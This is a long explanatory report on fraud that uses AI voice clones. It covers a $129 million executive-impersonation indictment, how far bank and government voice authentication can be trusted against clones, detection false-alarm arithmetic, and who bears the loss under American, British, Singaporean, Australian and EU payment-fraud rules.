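### The $129 million case

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. The Justice Department's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a scheme to defraud companies around the world. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI. An executive order told federal agencies to use the term that September, according to a November note from the law firm Arnold & Porter. News reports called the technology AI. No court has yet tested the allegations.

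The conduct ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). Prosecutors describe a method that developed the older executive impersonation scam in several steps:

1. An employee with authority to make payments received a message that seemed to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential deal. The message sometimes came through an electronic signature service such as DocuSign.
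2. The supposed chief executive then spoke to the employee by phone or video, with an AI-generated voice and in some cases an AI-generated face.
3. The chief executive referred the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm who was supposedly working on the same deal. The lawyer was another impostor.
4. The lawyer told the employee to wire the money to an account that the group controlled.

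An employee who doubted an unusual request from the boss would naturally want to check it with someone else, and the scheme cleverly provided a lawyer for that purpose. The confidentiality of the deal gave the employee a reason not to ask anyone in the office. Prosecutors say that Soall mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", with lines meant to persuade employees not to talk to their colleagues.

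Much of the deception had nothing to do with cloning. A person playing an unfamiliar lawyer does not have to sound like anybody in particular, although prosecutors say the group also used AI to imitate some of the lawyers. The cloned voice was most useful at the start, when the employee had to believe that the caller was the chief executive.

The Justice Department listed six victims, which each lost between $2.7 million and $11.6 million. They were hospital systems in Missouri and California, a Rhode Island bank, a Massachusetts mutual fund company, a Florida pet food company and a British financial technology company. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a blog post summarising the case, adds these losses up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. Prosecutors did not itemise the rest.

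The group targeted thousands of companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. If the other victims lost about as much on average as these six, only around two dozen thefts succeeded, which means most attempts failed and the scheme was still very profitable. The alleged total is about five times what Arup lost in Hong Kong.

One of the scheme's attempts failed in October 2024. An employee of a New York investment firm authorised a $2.85 million transfer after hearing from a fake chief executive and a fake lawyer, but the firm's operations department stopped the payment at the last moment (Edelson, 2026, *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*). The firm kept its money because a second department had the power to hold a payment, and nobody had to recognise a fake voice. The scheme allegedly continued for another 16 months.

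It is not clear who made the clones. Prosecutors accuse Hazan and Sheetrit of laundering the money and say that Hazan boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years. They have not publicly named the software or explained how the imitation worked. They also refer to other conspirators, so whoever operated the voice tools may not be among the three in custody.

### Why the old laws applied

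According to Bot Mutiny, prosecutors charged each man with the same seven counts: two for wire fraud and conspiracy to commit it, two for aggravated identity theft, and three for money laundering or conspiracy to commit it. None of these offences is specific to AI.

The wire fraud law, which Congress passed in 1952, forbids using an interstate or international wire communication, such as a phone call, an email or a bank transfer, in a scheme to get money by lying. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years. The lie in this case, "I am your chief executive, and this deal is real," would have been the same in an email or from a talented mimic.

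The law on aggravated identity theft adds two years to the sentence of anyone who uses another person's identity without permission while committing certain crimes, including wire fraud. A name counts as an identity, so using the names of real executives and lawyers is enough. Congress anticipated the use of voices to some extent, because the law's definition of identifying information has included a "voice print" since 1998. Whether a cloned voice counts as a voice print is an open question, but prosecutors do not need to answer it if they can show that the defendant used a real person's name.

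The Supreme Court narrowed this law in *Dubin v. United States* (2023), holding that the misuse of someone's identity must be central to what makes the conduct criminal. A doctor's office that overcharges for a real patient's treatment does not meet this test just because the patient's name is on the bill. Impersonating an executive almost certainly does, because the false identity persuades the employee to pay.

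Another advantage of using older laws is that prosecutors do not have to prove that a voice was artificial. That is often difficult, as it was in the British energy firm case and is in many distress scams. If defrauding someone with an AI voice were a separate crime, defendants could use this uncertainty as a defence. Under the wire fraud law, the jury only has to be sure that the defendant lied to get money. Prosecutors may still want to mention AI in court, because a judge might see it as a reason for a heavier sentence.

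The argument for new criminal laws is stronger where nobody loses money or where the old laws fit badly. Steve Kramer's Biden robocall was such a case, and his criminal trial ended in an acquittal. Theft by voice clone was illegal long before the technology existed, and the delays came from the time it took to find the people responsible.

### Reaching offenders abroad

Police arrested Soall in Spain on June 17, 2026, Hazan in Spain on August 5, and Sheetrit in Britain on September 7. The first arrest came about 23 months after the alleged scheme began and four months after it ended. The United States has requested the extradition of all three men, but the requests were still pending in November.

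Extradition takes time because the country that holds a suspect makes its own decision. Its courts usually check that the alleged conduct is a crime in both countries, and the suspect can argue against the transfer and appeal. Charging an old offence helps here too, because fraud is also a crime in Spain and Britain. A new American offence defined by the use of AI might have no equivalent there, although courts generally look at the conduct rather than the name of the crime. Citizenship can also complicate a request, since some countries are reluctant to hand over their own nationals. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* describes Soall as a Spanish-British national, Hazan as Israeli and Sheetrit as Israeli and Emirati.

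American prosecutors were fairly lucky that these men were in Spain and Britain, which have extradition treaties with the United States and police forces that cooperate with it. The outcome might well have been different if the three had stayed in a country that had no treaty or whose officials protected them.

The money is even harder to reach than the thieves. According to prosecutors, the companies' transfers went to accounts in nine countries, including Portugal, Slovakia, Singapore and China, and the group then converted the money into cryptocurrency. To follow one payment, an investigator may need records from banks in several countries, each with its own procedure for foreign requests, while the thieves can move the money on within hours. The prosecutors did not announce recovering any of it.

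Small cases are even harder. A $5 million theft from a hospital system can justify a long investigation in several countries, but the $5,400 that Deborah Del Mastro wired to Mexico probably cannot. Investigators have a reason to pursue losses that small only if they can show that one group is behind many calls.

### New task forces in November 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on March 6, 2026, directing a government-wide crackdown on scams and online fraud. On November 19, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security announced a Threat Disruption Center to interrupt the flow of victims' money to foreign criminal networks. According to Greig (2026), in *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime*, the center will sort victims' complaints, map the networks behind the scams and give private companies that work with victims a direct way to contact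 investigators.

Fighting distress scams requires connecting small complaints, and the centre's early figures suggest a useful emphasis on speed. TRM Labs, which supplies the centre's technology, said the centre had moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites, identified 101 new fraud networks for investigation, and added more than 6,600 scam-linked cryptocurrency addresses to a screening network. But these are a contractor's counts of activity, and most of them concern websites and cryptocurrency. A distress scam may involve only a phone call and a wire transfer.

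A second new body, the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, deals specifically with AI. It will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serve as its main link to a similar White House group, as Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. It aims to prevent the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to Bonk (2026) in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. News of the task force appeared on November 6, the day after prosecutors unsealed the $129 million indictment. Police had made all three arrests in that case by early September, so the task force cannot take credit for it.

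On November 24 the Justice Department (2026) announced the results of what it called its largest-ever crackdown on scammers, with action against more than 800 defendants in more than 400 cases since the March order. These totals cover scams of every kind, so they do not measure action against voice cloning. The crackdown did not require Congress to pass a law about AI, and its results suggest that prosecutors can move faster when the government gives fraud more staff and attention.

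## Did banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity?

Most banks that used voice authentication to confirm who is calling seem to have kept it, even though cheap cloning made it much less safe from early 2023. Commentators sometimes write as if banks had given it up, and *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* (Shearman, 2026) describes "a shift away from voice as a trusted primary authentication factor". But in 2026 large banks in the United States, Britain and Australia still offered it, some American credit unions were introducing it for the first time, and Britain's tax office had recently extended it to more phone lines. Banks that have changed anything have mostly added other checks.

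### How a bank recognises a voice

Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, describe the usual process:

1. Engineers train a neural network to tell speakers apart, as they do for the speaker encoder in a cloning system.
2. The customer enrols by giving several samples of speech. The network turns them into a list of numbers, which the bank stores as the customer's voiceprint.
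3. On a later call, the network makes a new list from the caller's voice, and the system calculates a score for how similar the two lists are.
4. The bank accepts the caller if the score is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise it usually falls back on security questions.

Banks collect voice samples in two ways. Customers who sign up for HSBC's *Voice ID* say "My voice is my password" up to five times, and repeat the phrase on later calls. Chase creates the voiceprint while the customer talks to a representative about something else, according to its *Security as unique as your voice*. A thief cannot get through an ordinary conversation with one recording of a known phrase, but software that clones a voice in real time removes much of that protection.

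The bank needs a threshold because nobody sounds exactly the same twice. A cold, a noisy street or a bad line will lower a genuine customer's score. A higher threshold lets in fewer impostors (false matches) but turns away more real customers (false non-matches). Banks tend to prefer a high threshold because a rejected customer can try again or answer questions, while an impostor may empty the account.

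The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better, and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%, for the biometric checks they permit, such as face and fingerprint recognition. A bank that achieved exactly these rates with voices would reject 5 of every 100 genuine callers at the first attempt and accept one of every 10,000 impostors.

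However, the false match rate counts only impostors who make no effort to sound like the customer, while a clone is designed to score highly. Suppose that clones of a customer's voice score as well as the customer does. A threshold that accepts 95% of the customer's calls will then also accept about 95% of the clones, and raising it enough to keep out the clones would keep out the customer too. The one-in-10,000 figure would still be accurate, but it would be almost useless for judging the bank's safety from cloning.

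For this reason some systems add a separate test, known as anti-spoofing or liveness detection, which looks for signs that a sound came from a recording or a computer. A bank needs this test as well as voice matching, which checks only whether the caller sounds like the customer, and it has to keep the test up to date with every new cloning system. Kamel and colleagues conclude that anti-spoofing defences are still largely reactive and that attackers who adapt can get past them.

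### Three years of warnings

Voice authentication could be fooled even before AI. In 2017 a BBC reporter's twin brother imitated him well enough to pass HSBC's check. But few criminals sound so much like their targets, and the method seemed to work well against the thieves of the time, who mostly relied on stolen personal details. HSBC UK (2021) reported that Voice ID had stopped almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year and had more than 2.8 million active users. The fraud figure is the bank's own and predates cheap voice cloning, but it helps explain why banks were reluctant to give the system up.

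In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, used an AI copy of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. The copy came from a free service. Rachel Tobac, who runs the company SocialProof Security, recommended that every organisation using voice authentication replace it as soon as possible, according to IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023). In March a Guardian journalist did the same with an Australian government benefits line, and in April a Wall Street Journal reporter fooled her bank's credit card line.

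These tests proved that a clone could pass the voice check, but not how often criminals would succeed, because each reporter already knew the account details that a thief would need to find. An HSBC customer, for instance, has to enter an account or card number before speaking. Kamel and colleagues cite the thefts from the British energy firm and Arup, and the $35 million transfer in the Emirates, as evidence that weaknesses in voice authentication now lead to large thefts, but the criminals in all three cases deceived people, not voice-matching software. There is strong public evidence that clones can beat banks' software, but little that criminals have stolen money this way.

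Senator Sherrod Brown, who then chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to six large companies on May 4, 2023: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Charles Schwab and TD Bank (Biometric Update, *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*). In the letter to TD (Senate Banking Committee, 2023), Brown asked, among other things, what a customer could reach after passing the voice check, how often the bank reassessed its tools, what it was doing about AI, and how it responded when someone got around the check. He gave the banks two weeks to answer.

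In July, Brown and three other senators summed up the banks' answers in a second letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2023), this one sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. They wrote that the banks did "not have a uniform and robust approach" to AI threats and asked the bureau to act under its existing powers. The senators did not say which banks had given weak answers, so the letter put little pressure on any one of them. The bureau does not appear to have made a rule about voice authentication in response.

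Two further warnings came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In March 2024, when it decided not to release its voice cloning tool widely, it encouraged banks to phase out voice authentication for account access (Speech Technology's *OpenAI Holds Off on Voice Cloning Tech for Now*). OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* later listed this phase-out among the goals of previewing the tool. On July 22, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint. "AI has fully defeated that," he said (Fortune's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’*, 2025). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who hosted the discussion, replied that finding new ways to verify people might be something to "think about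 partnering on", but she did not announce any new requirement for banks.

Altman had a commercial interest in the subject, since he also co-founded a company that verifies people by scanning their irises. ValidSoft, which sells voice authentication, also had an interest when it called OpenAI's advice misguided in *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024). The journalists' tests are more persuasive than either company's claims, because they show that the danger was real more than two years before Altman spoke.

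### What the banks did

The public pages of banks show what they offer customers, although a bank may also run checks that it does not advertise, such as whether a call comes from the customer's usual phone. Among the companies that received Brown's letter and the large banks abroad, the position is as follows:

- Chase still offered Voice ID to most customers in June 2026 and said it would expand the service to more products. A customer who passes the voice check faces fewer security questions, though staff may still ask some for certain requests.
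- Wells Fargo told a reporter in 2024 that it always pairs the voice check with other methods and that a voice alone will not open an account (KQED's *Why Does My Bank Want My Voice to Login?*).
- Charles Schwab still had a page about the service online in May 2026, but the text carries a 2014 notice, so it is weak evidence of what Schwab does now. Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* mentions that customers may need a PIN for higher-risk transactions.
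- Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and TD do not appear to have announced that they dropped voice authentication, but their current practice is unclear.
- Lloyds Banking Group, whose system Cox fooled, still offered the service in November 2026. Bank of Scotland's *Voice ID* covers customers of both Lloyds Bank and Bank of Scotland, and assures them that "only you" will be able to use your voice to get account information. Halifax, another of the group's banks, also uses voice recognition for some customers, according to a decision by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service.
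- HSBC still offered Voice ID in July 2026 to customers in Britain, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man, and told them that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice". The page describes enrolment in branches as something still to come, so HSBC probably wrote it years ago and never corrected it.
- Santander announced that it would combine the voice check with recognition of the customer's phone number (FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever*).
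- ANZ, one of Australia's largest banks, still had Voice ID in July 2026 for larger payments made through its app, such as transfers of more than $1,000 to another person.

ANZ's arrangement is safer than a voice check that gives access to an account over the phone, because the thief would also need to get into the customer's app. The pages from Lloyds and HSBC are more worrying because, even if both banks have good internal defences, they are telling customers something that journalists disproved in 2023.

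Some institutions adopted voice checks after the warnings. Bank of Ireland decided to add them to its phone service in May 2024, two months after OpenAI advised against them (Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*). In the United States, Service Federal Credit Union, with more than 350,000 members, had replaced its security questions with a voice system by October 2025, according to a press release from the supplier (CUInsight's *Service Federal Credit Union implements IllumaSHIELD™ to advance security*, 2025). Piedmont Advantage, a credit union in North Carolina, planned to start at the beginning of 2026 and to enrol members unless they opted out. Its *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* describes a voiceprint as "virtually impossible to fake or duplicate". Charter Oak Federal Credit Union presents voice checks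 as protection against AI-generated voices. A system with good liveness detection could provide that protection, but voice matching alone does not.

The clearest withdrawal came from a supplier, Amazon, which launched a voice authentication service for call centres in 2021, stopped accepting new customers in May 2025 and ended support on May 20, 2026. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* quotes a consultant, Simon Marchand, who blamed the closure on Amazon's lack of expertise and investment and did not mention cloning. Amazon recommended that its clients move to Pindrop, which also sells voice authentication, and provided a way to transfer their customers' voiceprints. Microsoft was due to release a preview of a similar feature for its own call-centre product three months after Amazon's service ended, according to Microsoft's *Use voice biometrics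 to authenticate for increased security* (2026). These decisions do not suggest that the industry is abandoning voice authentication.

Banks reacted in other ways. In a spring 2025 survey of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies, a third said their institution had experienced deepfake attacks and adjusted its processes, another 47% said they were preparing, and a fifth had no formal plan. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, which reports the survey, describes banks combining voice with a PIN or a security question. The survey also covered fake video and other AI deception, so the third that adjusted their processes may not have changed their voice checks.

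### Government phone lines

The Guardian journalist fooled the phone line of Centrelink, the Australian benefits service run by Services Australia. By February 2023, about 3.8 million people had voiceprints with Centrelink and another 7.1 million had registered with the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), according to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*. Hank Jongen of Services Australia defended voice recognition as "highly secure" and said that staff apply additional tests when they notice something unusual (YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition*).

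Services Australia and the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) both kept their voice checks. In February 2026 the Australian Government Architecture, a catalogue of government technology, still listed the Services Australia system, which lets callers identify themselves without a PIN or security questions. The ATO issued a new privacy notice for its system in January 2026 (*Privacy notice*, 2026). New Zealand's tax office was also using voice checks in August 2026, and required one for some of its automated services (Inland Revenue, *Verifying your identity*).

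Britain's tax office, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), expanded its use of voice identification. Between July and November 2025 it scheduled a new enrolment process for five phone lines, covering payroll tax, self-assessment, tax debts, child benefit and National Insurance. HMRC's *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025) explains that enrolled callers can skip the security questions by saying "my voice is my password". The first line joined two weeks before Altman's speech, and the other four after it.

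Earlier that year HMRC had told callers that voiceprints "cannot be replicated or stolen" (HMRC's *Voice Identification Privacy Notice*). HMRC stores the voiceprint in a private format that would probably be useless to a thief. But an impersonator needs only a recording of the taxpayer talking, and many people have posted one online.

### What the rules require

NIST has taken the strictest official position on voice authentication. Its July 2025 guidelines state: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." They allow other biometrics, such as fingerprints and faces, only together with a physical item the user has, such as a phone or security key, and require agencies to offer an alternative to biometrics.

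NIST gives several reasons for limiting biometrics in general. A false match rate does not account for active impersonation. Biometric features are not secret, and others can often obtain them online or without consent. A person whose fingerprint or voice has been copied cannot change it as easily as a password.

NIST also requires systems that compare biometric samples on a central computer to authenticate the sensor, or the device containing it, before capturing a sample. A bank can authenticate the camera on a phone it has linked to the customer. But on an ordinary call, the bank receives only sound and has no good way to know whether it came from a microphone or directly from cloning software.

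NIST's ban does not bind private banks, which can still lawfully accept a voice as proof of identity. *NIST SP 800-63B-4* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, 2025) covers people's access to government systems and is not intended to constrain standards elsewhere.

Bank supervisors have been less specific. In joint guidance in 2021, US supervisors told banks to assess their risks and use several authentication factors, or controls of similar strength, where one factor was not enough. They did not rule out voice checks, and no supervisor appears to have done so since. In the Halifax case, a customer wanted to know why he could not use voice recognition, and the British ombudsman treated the design of security systems as mainly a matter for the bank's commercial judgement. The ombudsman was therefore not deciding whether a bank acts reasonably by relying on voice recognition.

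Leaving the choice to banks has some advantages, since a rule against one technology can become outdated and supervisors may know less than the banks about which checks work. But it also meant no one had to act when the method's main assumption failed.

### Voice as one check among several

A month before OpenAI's advice, an article in the American Bankers Association's magazine, the ABA Banking Journal (2024), doubted that voice checks were suitable for protecting large transactions and critical operations. Many bankers and security advisers accept that a voice is not enough but want to keep it as one signal among several. Eva Velasquez, who heads the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit, compares combined checks to a bundle of twigs, which is much harder to break than one twig. A thief might have to clone the customer's voice, call from the customer's phone and know a PIN, which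 can make an attack on an ordinary account too expensive to be worthwhile.

Her colleague James Lee adds that the alternatives are weak too, because criminals have stolen so many Social Security numbers, addresses and dates of birth that they can often answer a bank's questions. In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration decided that asking identifying questions was no longer adequate. About 40% of its direct deposit fraud involved someone phoning to change a beneficiary's bank details. The agency's *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) directs people who want to change those details to an online account with two-factor authentication or to a local office. A bank that replaced voice checks with questions such as a mother's maiden name could easily become less secure.

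Voice checks also have practical benefits. Piedmont Advantage says they save up to a minute per call. Shearman notes that some people depend on them for accessibility. A person with poor eyesight or limited digital skills may find it hard to approve a login in an app.

Many institutions use a voice check in place of another check. HMRC and Service Federal Credit Union use it instead of security questions, and Chase uses it to ask fewer of them. If a caller can reach an account with a public account number and a voice, the voice may be the only real check. Adding a voice check to a PIN makes a bank safer, but replacing the PIN with a voice check may make it less safe.

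Lee also argued that most people have too little audio online to attract thieves, who prefer easy crimes they can repeat on a large scale. This was doubtful even in 2024, because systems could already clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Kamel and colleagues also find that voice deepfakes scale easily. Most customers probably face a low risk, but mainly because criminals have simpler ways to rob them.

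Voice checks can still help banks detect fraud. A match should count for little because a clone may produce one, but a mismatch may reveal a thief who did not use a clone. The Australian tax office also creates voiceprints in some cases of suspected unauthorised access, which could help investigators link several calls to one person. The safest arrangement would be to require another check before moving money, such as approval on a device linked to the account, and to use the voice mainly to decide which calls to examine more closely.

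### Detecting a cloned caller

Some banks hope to keep the voice channel safe with software that identifies AI-generated speech. Goldstein and Sattar (2026) report in *The voice fraud threat to banking* that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about 20-fold in 2024 and that roughly one in 750 banking calls that year was flagged as potentially fraudulent. They work for a company that sells fraud-detection services and do not explain how the calls were counted. They do acknowledge that detectors that perform well in the laboratory lose accuracy on real calls because of background noise and audio compression.

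Even an accurate detector will produce many false alarms, because most callers are honest. In a hypothetical example, a bank receives 750,000 calls, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, matching the rate of one in 750. Its detector catches 95% of the fraudulent calls and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It will therefore flag 950 fraudulent calls and 7,490 of the 749,000 honest ones, so only about one flagged call in nine will be fraudulent.

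The result changes greatly with the assumptions, all of them hypothetical:

| Fraudulent calls out of 750,000 | Frauds caught | Honest callers wrongly flagged | Frauds flagged | Honest callers flagged | Frauds among all flagged calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 950 | 7,490 | about 1 in 9 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 749 | more than half |
| 1,000 | 80% | 5% | 800 | 37,450 | about 1 in 48 |
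| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 7,499 | about 1 in 80 |

The third row shows how much a bank could lose if its detector worked worse on noisy phone lines than in the laboratory. The fourth row may be closer to reality for cloned voices, because the one-in-750 figure covers calls that only looked suspicious, and many real frauds involve a thief using his own voice and a stolen password.

A bank that refused service to everyone flagged would therefore turn away far more customers than criminals in most of these cases. It could instead ask flagged callers to confirm their identity in a second way, such as through the bank's app. In the first example, it would have to ask about 8,440 callers, just over 1% of the total. The extra check seems worthwhile to stop 950 frauds, provided it does not also depend on the caller's voice or on personal details that a thief could have bought.

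Goldstein and Sattar recommend combining voice analysis with the caller's behaviour and transaction details. A request to send a customer's savings to a new foreign account deserves attention however the caller sounds. Unlike voice authentication, this kind of check can also help when the caller really is the customer. Deborah Del Mastro sent her money to Mexico herself, so even a perfect identity test would not have stopped the payment.

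## Who bears the loss when a cloned voice persuades someone to pay?

In the United States, a person who sends money to a criminal because of a cloned voice usually bears the whole loss. American law mainly covers payments made by a thief, rather than authorised payment fraud, in which the victim is deceived into making the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most people who are tricked into sending money to another British account. This rule is not specific to AI, but it probably does more for victims of cloned voices than any American rule about AI voices.

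### Where American law draws the line

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, limit what customers can lose through an "unauthorized" transfer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) explain that a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer started it without permission and the customer gained nothing from it. The bank must investigate promptly and correct the error. It cannot increase the customer's liability for carelessness, even for writing the PIN on the card.

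Suppose a woman in Ohio gets a call from what sounds like her son, saying he has caused a car crash and is in jail. A supposed lawyer then asks for $15,000 for bail. If she sends the money through her bank's app, Regulation E gives her no right to a refund. Because she started the transfer herself, it counts as authorised even though the voice was fake.

Suppose the lawyer instead persuades her to read out her login details and a confirmation code, then moves the $15,000 himself. The CFPB considers that transfer unauthorized because a customer who is tricked into giving up this information has not consented to it. If she reports it within two business days, she will normally lose no more than $50.

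If a victim orders a bank wire at a branch, Regulation E generally does not apply. State commercial law governs most wires, and it also leaves her with the loss on a payment she ordered.

The distinction probably seemed sensible in 1978. A bank controls its cards and passwords and can improve them, but it often cannot know why a customer wants to send money. But by 2022, instant payment apps had made it easy to send money to a stranger. The Atlanta Fed (2022) described scam victims who asked for refunds but were not eligible because they had started the transfers themselves.

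Some American victims get refunds, but mostly because a company chooses to pay. In June 2023 Zelle, a payment network owned by large banks, began requiring its members to repay victims of certain impostor scams. Zelle's chief executive said it paid in 90% of the cases the policy covered, according to Payments Dive. But a Senate investigation found that the change affected fewer than 20% of scam victims and led to only $18.3 million in refunds in its first six months, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Can Congress force banks and Zelle to cover your scam losses?*.

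### The same payment in Britain

If a woman in Leeds gets the same call and sends roughly £11,000, about the same amount, she will probably get nearly all of it back. The rule took effect on October 7, 2024. It covers Faster Payments, the system that handles most everyday bank transfers in Britain, and the Bank of England made a similar rule for CHAPS, a system for large same-day payments. Her claim would normally go as follows:

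1. She reports the fraud to her bank, which usually decides within five business days but can take up to 35 if it needs more information.
2. Her bank repays her. It may deduct up to £100, unless it considers her vulnerable.
3. The bank that received the money pays her bank half of the refund.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, sets out what the customer must do in return for reimbursement. APP stands for authorised push payment, the British term for this kind of transfer. The customer must pay attention to warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and, where required, agree to a police report. A bank would struggle to call her careless just for believing the voice, since most people cannot reliably tell a good clone from a real voice.

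The refund rule caps refunds at £85,000 per claim. The British consumer group Which? reports in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* that the regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after concerns from parts of the banking industry. The lower cap still covers more than 99% of eligible claims and more than 95% of their value.

The more important limits concern where the money goes and who sends it. The rule does not cover card payments, international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or cash handed to a courier, so it would not have helped Deborah Del Mastro, who wired her money to Mexico. It protects only individuals, very small businesses and small charities, which excludes companies the size of Arup. The British energy firm would not have qualified either, because it was too large and its money went to Hungary.

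### What the British rule has achieved

In the 18 months to March 31, 2026, banks and other payment firms repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which about 301,500 were eligible. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and refused 3% because the customer had not taken enough care.

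The 88% figure leaves out losses the rule does not cover, so it overstates victims' chances of a refund. Frontier Economics compared refunds with all confirmed authorised payment fraud in Britain and found the share repaid had risen from 54% to 65%. The share ranged across firms from 21% to 94%, although differences in record-keeping explain some of that gap.

The rule's effect on fraud is less certain. Frontier Economics estimated that losses over Faster Payments were about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower after the rule took effect than in 2023. Payment firms' extra costs, mainly for preventing fraud and handling claims, were £44 million to £56 million a year, so the estimated benefit was larger than the cost.

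Banks dispute this. Their trade association, UK Finance (2026), replied that authorised payment fraud had risen 19% in 2025. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further 22% rise in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

Both sets of figures can be right because they use different dates. UK Finance dates a loss to when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it to when the victim paid. Victims of investment scams may not realise for a year or more that they have lost their money, so many claims from 2025 concern payments made before the rule. Frontier Economics included only scams that victims reported within six months, so it missed many of those that took longest to discover. Its method suits distress scams much better, because the victim usually learns the truth as soon as the real relative answers the phone.

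Differences between firms are evidence that the rule caused the fall. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut it by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This fits the incentives, because a bank that lets criminals open accounts now has to pay half of their victims' refunds. But firms with unusually high fraud in one period would tend to improve anyway, and there was no comparison group because the rule applied to every firm at once.

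Some criminals probably also changed their methods. Individuals' losses on international transfers, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, it would offset a little over half of the £73 million fall, though this comparison is rough because the two figures use different dates. None of these figures separates cloned voices from other deceptions.

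### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

*Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026), a guide for policymakers, lists Singapore and Australia alongside Britain as countries with national frameworks. The frameworks differ greatly in what they offer victims.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers phishing, in which a criminal steals login details, for example through a fake website, and then moves the money. Banks and telephone companies have duties such as sending customers instant payment alerts or blocking suspicious text messages. A bank that fails in its duties pays the whole loss. If only the telephone company fails, the telephone company pays. If both meet their duties, the customer bears the loss. Much like Regulation E, the framework does not cover payments that victims make themselves.

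Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act places duties on industries that the government designates, with banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to be designated first. These companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and the maximum fines exceed A$50 million. Victims do not automatically get refunds. They can seek compensation through complaints and an ombudsman if a company failed in its duties, but such a failure is harder to prove than the scam itself. In December 2025, ten months after the law passed, *The State of Global Scam Prevention* (Palla, 2025) praised the framework but called its execution slow.

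Under the European Union payment rules that negotiators agreed in November 2025, a bank must refund a customer who was tricked into paying by a criminal posing as that bank, provided that the customer also reports the fraud to the police. This automatic refund would not apply if the criminal posed as a relative using a cloned voice. Banks can also be liable if they lack proper fraud controls, and online platforms can owe banks money if they leave up fraudulent content that they know about.

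| | Start date | Does the victim of the $15,000 distress call get a refund? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1978 | No, unless the bank chooses to pay |
| Britain | October 2024 | Yes, if the money went to another British account |
| Singapore | December 2024 | No |
| Australia | Passed February 2025, with duties starting industry by industry | Only if a company failed in its duties |
| European Union | Agreed November 2025, with a transition period before it applies | Not automatically, but possibly if the bank's fraud controls were inadequate |

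On December 4, 2026, Ireland's central bank told firms to do more for victims (The Irish Times, *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says*, 2026). Authorised payment fraud cost the Irish €74.8 million and made up more than 45% of payment fraud by value, up from 35% in 2024 (The Dublin Channel, *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*).

### Who should pay?

American banks accept that AI makes scams more convincing, but they want the companies that carry the scams to take more responsibility. Benda, testifying for the American Bankers Association in July 2026, told senators that a criminal may have been talking to the victim for days or months before the bank sees a payment. He recommended eight measures, none of which would require anyone to repay victims. They include the telephone proposals described earlier and a law requiring online platforms to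 verify advertisers and investigate reports of fraudulent advertisements within 72 hours.

Benda supported his argument with a survey of 14 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, another industry group. The banks identified an average of 26,196 bank-impersonation scams each in 2025, up 150% from 2024. Scams that started over telephone networks rose 124%. Social media companies took nearly two weeks on average to remove content that impersonated a bank, and they left more than a fifth of requests unanswered.

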